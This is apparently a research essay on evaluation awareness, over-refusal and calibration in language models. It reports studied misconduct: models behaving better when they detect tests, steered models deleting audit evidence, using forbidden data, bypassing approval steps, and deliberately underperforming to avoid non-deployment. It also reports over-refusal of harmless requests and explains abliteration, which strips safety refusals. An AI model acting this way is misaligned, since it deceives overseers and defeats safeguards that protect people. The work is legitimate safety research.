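Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes of this kind for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each example for their main probe has a prompt asking whether the model knows it is being evaluated, followed by the answer yes or no. The probe's direction is the difference between the activations at the two answers. On a separate benchmark, the probe scored an AUC of 0.816, where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

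A probe built from yes and no answers without the question about testing scored 0.682, so its lead over guessing was more than half the main probe's. The main probe may therefore be partly detecting a general difference between yes and no. Nguyen and colleagues also picked the best of 80 layers on the same benchmark, which tends to inflate the score.

The researchers then ran the probe on existing tests of deception. It classed 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading test as test-like, 94.2% in a test of deliberate underperformance, and only 37% in a set of shorter, more realistic prompts. It also flagged some real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. The probe may therefore be detecting how a prompt looks rather than whether the model believes it is being tested. The same doubt applies to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*,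 which reports that probe-measured awareness rises steadily with size across 15 models. Larger models may simply represent everything about a prompt more clearly.

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, because the model could represent that a prompt comes from a test without this affecting its behaviour. To find out whether the model uses the information, a tester has to remove it. In one method, called amnesic probing, the tester projects out the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until no new probe does better than guessing. The tester then compares the resulting behaviour with the model's behaviour after removing the same number of random directions. If only the real removal changes the behaviour, the model was using the information, or something entangled with it. The probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how large the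 change will be, because the model may ignore information that is easy to read and rely on a faint signal.

### Backups, and features with two roles

When a tester removes one component, another may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of the token that begins a refusal, and a later component adds 2, but only when the first is missing. Deleting the first component then lowers the score by 1 instead of 3. To measure the full 3, the tester deletes the first component while holding all the later ones at their normal values. A large gap between the two measurements shows that the component has a backup.

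Training changes many weights at once, so it could weaken the backup as well as the ablated component. A small loss under ablation, which depends on the backup still working, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the behaviour is safe to train away.

Steering can mislead in another way, because the same feature may push behaviour in different directions at different strengths. Anthropic describes a case in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report published with the model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable theme. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials. Both weakening and moderately strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching. Weakening it led the model to do the task by ordinary means without ever considering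 the risky step, while strengthening it made the model refuse more often. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misconduct, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

Training can also change the mechanism. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of Mythos Preview's training, and found no clear link between a feature's effect under steering and how much training changed the feature's activity. Steering shows what a direction does in the current model, but the trained model may use it differently, so a tester has to repeat the experiment after training.

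### A model with a known reaction to tests

Researchers can check the method on a model whose reaction to tests is known. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) made such a model in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. They first trained it on documents stating that it writes Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always means it is being evaluated. (Type hints are notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds.) They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings. The finished model wrote them more often in tests than in ordinary use.

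Steering against test awareness made the model behave during tests as it did in deployment. Hua and colleagues had computed the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so the direction could not simply have captured the new habit. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so a general loss of restraint under steering can't explain the result. However, the researchers had deliberately tied this habit to test awareness. When a model develops its own reactions to tests, the link between test awareness and behaviour may be weaker and spread over more directions.

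### Weakening test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the same kind of experiment on a commercial model. During training, several features that seemed related to recognising tests became more active on safety evaluations, including one that responded to fake or suspicious content and another that responded to fiction. Anthropic steered against 14 directions at every token. Ten were features of this kind, and four were computed from the differences between contrasting prompts, such as statements that a scenario is fictional and statements that it is real.

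The main test used 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model can delete audit files that show it received payments linked to its recommendations. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being in a test in more than 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Steering with each of the 14 directions made these remarks significantly rarer. Some directions also produced misbehaviour, at rates of up to 8–9%, though most stayed at zero or between 1% and 5%. Ten random features, applied at the same strength as the chosen ones, reduced the remarks by less and produced no misbehaviour.

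If Anthropic ran each random feature on all 100 scenarios, about 1,000 runs produced no misconduct, so 8 or 9 cases in 100 are unlikely to be chance. A direction that produced one or two cases is much weaker evidence. The random features are also a better control for the chosen features than for the four contrast directions, because Anthropic matched them in length to the chosen features, while the contrast directions varied in length.

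The effect depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always mentioned the test and never misbehaved. Steering raised misconduct to a few per cent, or one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned tests only 10% of the time, and misconduct stayed at zero under steering.

Steering had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. It removed almost all of the model's remarks about being tested, and steering along some directions raised misconduct on the honeypots above about 11%, the rate for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering. The finished model never exceeded that rate. Anthropic concludes that test awareness explains some of the improvement during training, but that the model's conduct also improved in ways that did not depend on test awareness.

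Anthropic also ran automated audits, in which another model invented scenarios, played the other parts and scored the result. In these audits, steering made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to comply with harmful instructions, but the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one scenario, it had access to user data marked "do not use" that would improve its results on a competitive task. Without steering, it excluded the data, but when steering weakened the feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data while writing that this violated the stated policy.

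These experiments show what happens when someone steers the model along the directions, but not whether the directions matter without steering. To test this, Anthropic ran each honeypot ten times on the earlier version of the model and checked whether the natural activity of four features predicted which runs would involve misconduct. Among runs without a remark about testing, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Test awareness seems to be one of many influences on what the model does in a given run.

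### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, mostly with directions from contrasting prompts. The table combines results from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, and Claude Mythos 5 (*System Card*, June 2026).

| Model | Awareness directions weakened | Misconduct that rose most | Little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four, one with a clear effect | Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts | Blackmail, research sabotage, flattery |
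| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Three, all with moderate effects | Cooperation with misuse | Power-seeking, self-preservation |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Three, one with a clear effect | Accepting authorisation it could not verify, bypassing approval steps | Power-seeking, help with weapons |

(A system prompt is the set of instructions that whoever deploys the model gives it in advance.)

As with Sonnet 4.5, the steered models mostly became more compliant. In Mythos Preview, scores for unprompted deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The increases were also modest compared with other models. Steered Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but less than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Steered Mythos Preview misbehaved less than either unsteered Opus 4.6 or unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.6. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the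 steered models, because the unsteered ones kept whatever benefit they got from recognising tests.

Effect sizes are not comparable between system cards. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic set the steering strength at 0.1 of the average activation size in the middle layer, which was about the highest strength that didn't garble their output. For Mythos 5, it used 0.01 and chose 200 scenarios in which remarks about tests were especially common.

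Test awareness is becoming harder to avoid. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

### Whether the steering itself caused the misconduct

The random features are good evidence that Sonnet 4.5's misconduct on the honeypots did not come only from the disturbance that any steering causes. For the later models, Anthropic built control directions from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, these controls had smaller effects than the test-awareness directions.

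The Mythos 5 result is less convincing. According to its card, the controls had effects on misconduct "of comparable or smaller magnitude" when compared with the most effective awareness direction. If steering the model towards or away from trains can raise misconduct about as much, the rise is weak evidence about test awareness. The awareness direction did reduce remarks about tests, which the controls did not do consistently.

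A direction can also contain more than its label suggests. One of the most frequently used directions contrasts an assistant being tested with an assistant having a conversation. The Mythos 5 card cites work by Aranguri and Bloom suggesting that steering along this direction may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic's own experiments support this. A friendlier model might agree to more harmful requests even if steering hasn't reduced its test awareness. This matters most for Opus 4.6, where this was the only one of four directions with a clear effect. Another, derived from prompts used by Hua and colleagues, had a much smaller effect.

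The Sonnet 4.5 directions could include friendliness even though the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour. Anthropic had cited this absence to argue that the directions were unlikely to include anything about ethics. The direction that worked best in Mythos 5 may represent misconduct as well as awareness, because its prompts describe an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* takes a more promising approach, separating the difference between test and deployment into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing what to do.

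Steering might also damage the model's judgement. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 played a company's assistant that had been sharing the company's techniques with students and had a chance to delete the evidence. It normally refused. When the testing-or-conversation direction was weakened, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic points out that an unsteered model rarely misbehaves without reasoning about it, and that the steering may simply have made the model think less well.

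The Mythos 5 results are some evidence against that explanation. In the transcripts with the largest effects, the model often identified the problem with a request in its reasoning, then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that test awareness may help the model act on its concerns more than it helps the model notice them. A model that still notices the problem has kept much of its judgement, at least at this lower strength.

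### Safeguard or distortion

Even if the steering weakened only test awareness, the rise in misconduct may simply mean that the unsteered scores overstated how well the model behaves. But asking whether a situation is genuine may also help the model recognise attempts at misuse, a possibility Anthropic raises for Opus 4.6. If so, training away this questioning would remove a safeguard in ordinary use.

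Neither explanation requires the model to be scheming. Anthropic notes in the Sonnet 4.5 card that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

To tell the two explanations apart, a tester needs to know how often awareness occurs in ordinary use. In its audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found mostly unspoken signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns. It found them in seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from coding sessions inside the company, and the model never mentioned a test. This suggests test scores may overstate how well the model behaves in ordinary use. But most coding sessions contain nothing like an attempted crime, so there was little to make the model suspicious. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5 card that it has no reliable source of real conversations with stakes as high as those in its audits.

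The result also depends on how testers measure awareness. Anthropic compared three measures in Mythos 5: a tool that translates activations into sentences, probes, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three could distinguish audits from real coding sessions and gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly across transcripts. Audits based on real coding sessions looked like ordinary use on the probes, but not on the other two measures. A team that used only probes might therefore conclude that its tests had become realistic when the model could still recognise them.

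### Awareness that goes with worse behaviour

Recognising a test does not always improve a model's conduct. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of metagaming, its term for reasoning about how one might be graded or monitored. The study compared the released version of OpenAI's o3 model with a version from late in capabilities training. In a scenario that pressured the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, where the model learned that a high quiz score would prevent its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

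In both scenarios metagaming and misconduct moved together, whereas in the steering experiments misconduct rose as awareness fell. Much else changed between the two versions of o3, so the figures don't show that metagaming caused misconduct. Metagaming could still lead to misconduct, though. A model that has worked out how a quiz score will be used can do badly on purpose. A model may also recognise a test of its ethics but wrongly conclude that the graders want it to follow every instruction, and behave accordingly.

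A model may also become less careful because it believes its environment is fake. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5 was significantly more willing than Mythos 5.1 to take dangerous actions when each was convinced it was in a simulation. The card's analysis of internal states also includes cases in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 appeared to regard its environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. In other cases it appeared to recognise a test, did not mention it, and behaved well. Anthropic drew these cases mostly from transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

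If awareness prevents misconduct in some scenarios and causes it in others, the two effects can cancel out in an average, so a tester should report each kind of scenario separately.

### The remark and the recognition behind it

The steering experiments weaken the model's recognition of tests, but a developer who complains about test awareness usually wants the model to remark on tests less often. In the Sonnet 4.5 audits, settings that produced fewer of these remarks tended to produce more misconduct, though the trend was noisy. Anthropic says this fits two explanations. Recognising a test may lead the model both to remark on it and to behave well, or making the remark may itself help prevent misconduct. If the first is right, a developer could remove the remark alone without making the model behave worse, but an overseer would lose a useful warning. If the second is right, removing the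 remark would make misconduct more likely.

A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that comes closer to testing the remark. Researchers studying covert misbehaviour removed the part of the model's reasoning where it recognised a test, and covert behaviour increased. This suggests that the model's written reasoning affects its behaviour. Removing neutral passages of the same length would be a good control.

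A model can also stop remarking that it is being tested while still often recognising the test. In its blackmail test, Anthropic used steering to nearly eliminate these remarks from Opus 4.6. It then looked for unspoken awareness by sampling 50 tokens from each transcript and using a tool that describes activations in words. Steering had substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but it was still fairly common. Misconduct stayed near zero, but the model's good behaviour may still have depended on recognising the test.

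Training against the remarks could have a similar result. OpenAI warns that a model trained this way may only get better at avoiding detection. OpenAI has not yet established whether o3 stopped metagaming in the log scenario or only stopped writing about it. A developer can check by fitting new probes after a trial round of training and repeating the steering. If the probes still separate tests from ordinary use, and steering still increases misconduct more than the controls do, the training has probably removed the remarks but left the model's dependence on test awareness in place.

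## Separating needed refusals from needless ones

Some refusals are load-bearing and others are useless. Refusing to help someone who is planning to kill a person might save a life, but refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task, protects nobody. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, call the mistaken kind over-refusal, and give the example of a model that declines to translate a passage because its wording is sensitive. Developers want to train over-refusal away, but the same mechanism may produce both kinds of refusal, so weakening it could remove the needed ones too.

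### What a single refusal rate hides

Suppose a team tests its model on 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, then tries two ways of making it refuse less.

| Requests refused | Before | After a blunt change | After a selective change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (of 100) | 96 | 60 | 96 |
| Harmless (of 900) | 104 | 50 | 14 |
| All (of 1,000) | 200 | 110 | 110 |

Both changes lower the overall refusal rate from 20% to 11%. But after the blunt change the model answers 40 harmful requests, up from 4. Its overall accuracy still rises from 89.2% to 91.0%, because harmless requests are nine times as common in this test and the 54 more it answers outnumber the 36 more harmful ones. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so overall accuracy would hide even more of the harm there. The team therefore has to report both the share of harmless requests refused and the share of harmful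 requests answered.

The best-known tests of over-refusal are *XSTest* (2023) and *OR-Bench* (2024). *XSTest* pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. *OR-Bench* automatically generates large numbers of borderline prompts and counts a refusal as mistaken if a safe and plausible answer was possible. By that standard, a model should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for.

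### Whether the two rates move together

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often 21 open models refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones. Under a strict trade-off between over-refusal and safety, models that refused more harmless requests would answer fewer harmful ones, and the correlation would be close to −1. Results for four of the models on OR-Bench show how much the combinations of the two rates vary.

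| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no clear relation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones among 72 models, with a correlation of −0.099. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a strong rank correlation of 0.836.

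The choice of harmless prompts may explain part of the conflict. *SSP-Bench* uses questions close to the boundary of what a model should answer, and its over-refusal scores had a weak negative correlation with XSTest's. A model's rank on one over-refusal test can therefore be a poor guide to its rank on another. The mix of models also matters, because a model like Airavata, which does badly on both counts, can hide a trade-off among the better ones.

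Comparing models within a family comes closer to showing a developer what happens when one model changes. In the robotics study, among models that rarely carried out harmful instructions, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in cybersecurity coding tests, where Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 responded safely to most harmful single-turn requests and still had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

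Both rates can also vary widely by subject. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those mentioning Jewish people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A team might fix much of its over-refusal by working on a few such subjects. It should be more careful about interpreting small changes in the rate of harmful answers, because the study's two judge models agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were harmful.

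### The refusal direction and what depends on it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced refusal in 13 open chat models largely to one direction in each model's activations. Removing this direction by projection stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

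Removing the direction hardly changed scores on most standard benchmarks. In the largest model from each of five families, scores for general knowledge, school science and grade-school maths changed by at most 1.5 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what models learn to refuse. Some of the drop may therefore come from a greater willingness to go along with dubious premises rather than a loss of knowledge.

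*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) gives a fuller account of the benefits and harms of removing refusals. Courts legitimately need text about crimes, which models sometimes soften or omit. Removing the refusal direction reduced over-refusal on XSTest to zero and cut the share of summaries with softened content from 12.3% to 3.7%. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point, but TruthfulQA fell by 7.1 points and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. A court might accept that in a closed system used only by its staff, but a company with a public chatbot could not.

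The removal, informally called "abliteration", can also change how a model makes decisions unrelated to refusing. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared 21,600 decisions by original and altered models from two families. The altered models were more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words of uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. In an earlier pilot, the two models had been compressed with different tools, and this mismatch made it look as if the removal had eliminated doubt altogether. Anyone who compares a downloaded altered model with the original can make the same mistake.

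Later work has also revised the claim that there is only one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete requests and tasks the model cannot do. Many of the directions differed substantially, but adding any of them increased both needed and needless refusals. The choice of direction mainly affected how the refusals were worded, with one direction producing moral objections and another producing terse expressions of confusion.

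Part of this result follows from the strength of the steering. Joad and colleagues chose test prompts on which each unsteered model was right half the time, and half of the prompts were harmful. A model steered into refusing everything would also be right half the time, whichever direction was used. Many of the settings came close to making the model refuse everything. The parallel rise in the two rates as the steering got stronger is more informative.

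Removing a direction was more selective than adding one. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so something else in the model also supports some refusals.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A model could refuse a harmless request because it misjudges the request as harmful, or because something in the wording triggers a refusal anyway. These faults need different fixes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell them apart.

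One study compared a model's activations at two points in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some standard formatting. At each point, the study located two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused lay closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the request, but closer to the refused cluster at the end of the prompt. The model seems to have represented these requests as harmless and refused them anyway.

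To check that the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests that made the model answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm.

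A commenter on *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' LessWrong summary of their work, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely. That weakens their test, because "No" is a refusal word, so the steered model might say it whether or not it represents the request as harmful. Neutral labels such as A and B would remove the problem. The clustering result does not depend on this test, so the case for separate representations of harmfulness and refusal remains fairly good.

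A developer can start by collecting harmless requests that the model refuses and measuring the harmfulness signal for each. If the signal is low, the repair should target how the model gets from judging a request to refusing it. If the signal is high, training should teach the model that such requests are harmless. However, the signal cannot show whether needed refusals have survived a change. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the models stopped refusing them but the signal barely changed.

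*HARC* (2026) trains models to couple the two directions more tightly, so that attackers find it harder to suppress refusals of requests the model recognises as harmful. Its reported gains are in safety, but tighter coupling could in principle also reduce over-refusal, since the model would be less likely to refuse requests it judged harmless.

### Reducing only the needless refusals

Over-refusal may come from safety training that generalises too far. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimated how strongly training on one prompt affects a model's response to another, and found that throughout safety training, learning to refuse toxic prompts had a particularly strong effect on responses to prompts that only looked toxic. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that the closer a harmless request was in meaning to phrases the model had learned to associate with refusal, the more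 likely the model was to refuse it.

This suggests changing the training data to reduce needless refusals. Developers often mix ordinary harmless requests into safety training, but training on a request for a soup recipe does little to teach the model that it can explain how to kill a Python process. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* instead used harmless examples that resembled the triggers. Over-refusal fell substantially, and the models kept strong defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals. The study counted refusals mostly by keyword, so it may have missed answers that avoided the usual refusal phrases but still gave no help.

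Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to separate needed from needless refusals inside the model without further training. They computed one direction from harmful requests and another from harmless requests that the model tended to refuse. The two overlapped, so they subtracted from the second the part it shared with the first, and removed only the remainder from the model. For example, if the direction for needed refusals is (1, 0) and the one for needless refusals is (0.8, 0.6), the shared part is (0.8, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0.6). The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat depended heavily on this subtraction.

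| Version of the model | Harmful requests answered | Difficult harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Whole needless-refusal direction removed | 46.1% | 100% |
| Only the remainder removed | 3.1% | 65.6% |

The second version answers all of the harmless requests but also nearly half of the harmful ones, so someone who measured only the harmless requests would have chosen it.

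The selective version worked less well on other models and may have made some of them slightly less safe. Across five models, the share of difficult harmless requests answered rose by between 13 and 51 percentage points. On a separate set of 100 harmful requests, three of the models each answered two more than before, and the other two answered the same number. Two extra answers could easily be chance, but no model answered fewer, and a test of 100 requests could miss a real rise of several percentage points.

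Wang and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that uses a classifier to decide when to intervene. With the earlier method, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 91.8% of XSTest's safe prompts and 6.5% of the unsafe ones. With theirs, it answered 85.2% of the safe prompts and none of the unsafe ones. Which method is better depends on how serious a harmful answer would be for the developer.

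Another reason to test behaviour after such a change is that the subtraction puts the two directions at right angles but doesn't guarantee that needed refusals will survive. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found several independent directions that affect refusal, and showed that two directions at right angles can still interact when someone intervenes on them.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

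Models also decline when they don't know the answer. If those refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals, reducing safety refusals may also make the model invent facts.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has a question the model cannot answer because it concerns something fictional or unsupported, a question it should not answer for safety reasons, and a slightly edited, answerable version of each. They computed a refusal direction for each kind of refusal and measured the cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models.

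A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first determines that it will refuse and determines the reason only in its last layers. The probe results are consistent with this, but probes show only what information is present. The steering experiments added refusal directions, so they don't show what removing one would do.

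*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* did test that. Weakening the safety direction in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, also made it less likely to decline questions about invented people and things. When asked who played Susie Trenton, a character who does not exist, the original model reasoned that it couldn't recall her and gave no name. The steered model named an actress who doesn't exist either. The study counted how often the models declined but didn't score the answers they gave. Since questions about invented people and things have no true answer, fewer refusals of those questions almost certainly mean more fabrication.

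Weakening the direction for ambiguous questions barely changed how often the model refused unsafe requests, but it made the model refuse less often when it didn't know the answer. A team that wanted fewer requests for clarification could therefore ship a model that passes every safety test but makes more things up.

The size of the overlap is uncertain. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine between the safety and knowledge directions was only 0.19, far below Son and colleagues' figures. The two studies used different models and prompts. Son and colleagues also used the layer where the directions agreed most, whereas the 0.19 compares directions from two different layers, each chosen because steering worked best there. Even the lower figure came with a clear change in behaviour, so a small cosine doesn't guarantee that the two kinds of refusal are independent.

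Attempts to make a model more truthful can also weaken its safety refusals. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a direction towards false answers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then steered the model the opposite way. At the strongest setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. At a milder setting, accuracy reached 15.6% and 2.2% of harmful requests succeeded. A sham control would show how much of the damage was specific to truthfulness. Mahmoud and colleagues found that some attention heads, components that move information between tokens, were involved in both false answers and refusals.

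Removing refusals lowers TruthfulQA scores, and raising those scores removes refusals. Both can happen if refusal and truthfulness share components, because a change to one then disturbs the other. A team that reduces refusals should therefore also ask its model about people and books that don't exist, and a team that trains against fabrication should retest its model on harmful requests.

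## Checking whether hedged answers keep a model calibrated

A model that is unsure can decline to answer, or hedge with a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm not certain, but". Hedges make answers longer and can sound evasive, so developers often want fewer of them. But hedges are worth keeping if they help readers tell which answers they can rely on and which are worth checking. The basic test is to compare how often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong.

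### What hedging does for a reader

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and hedges 200 of them.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| Unhedged | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 20% |

A reader who checks all 200 hedged answers catches 120 of the 200 errors. If the developer deletes the hedges and changes nothing else, accuracy stays at 80%, but the reader no longer knows which answers to check. Checking 200 answers at random would catch only about 40 errors.

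People act on hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 participants trivia questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer. When the opening was hedged, about 90% chose to look the answer up. When it was confident ("I'm certain it's"), nearly 90% relied on it. Participants relied just as much on plain openings such as "The answer is". Deleting a hedge therefore affects readers in much the same way as adding a claim of certainty.

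An AI's misplaced confidence can also keep hurting people's decisions after its hedges become reliable. In another version, with feedback after each question, participants whose AI hedged exactly when it was wrong made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers early on. They made the right choice 76% of the time during that phase and only 86% afterwards, when the hedges were reliable.

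Real models' hedges are much less informative than those in the game. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But the models hedged only about a quarter of their wrong answers, and the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.56, where guessing would score 0.5. By these figures, about 200 of nearly 1,170 answers contained a hedge. Checking those 200 would catch about 128 errors, while checking 200 answers at random would catch about 89. Removing the hedges would take some useful information away from readers, though far less than in the example above.

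The same models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They hedged these wrong answers about as often as they hedged wrong answers to complete questions, so asking seems to have protected users better than hedging did.

### How training makes hedges rarer

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues examined the human comparisons behind one such model. Raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text, and they chose plain text 9% more often than confidently worded text. The reward model had a much stronger preference for plain text. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings contained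 no answer, so the lower scores could not reflect accuracy.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of identical responses, adding a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other. The models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the response itself. More recent reward models have a similar bias. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), their accuracy at picking the correct answer drops by an average of 22.6% when that answer expresses uncertainty.

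Benchmarks discourage "I don't know" even without any human preference for confidence, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for guessing = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0.

If wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even 1%. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses and scores 76 on average, with 24 wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

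Deducting k points for each wrong answer changes the incentive. The expected score for guessing becomes

p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the benchmark should set k = t ÷ (1 − t). For a threshold of 50%, k is 1, and for 75% it is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). With k = 1, the guessing model's score falls to 52, while the cautious one still scores 70. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state such a threshold in their instructions.

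Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive. Under GRPO, an attempt that says "I don't know" gets the same credit as a wrong one, and that credit is negative whenever another attempt at the same question guesses right. This reward doesn't penalise "I think it's Paris" if Paris is right. We therefore expect correctness rewards mainly to make models abstain less, and human preferences mainly to make them drop phrases such as "I think". We can't tell from these incentives alone how much either has affected a particular model.

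### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave the best-known early evidence that training after pretraining harms calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

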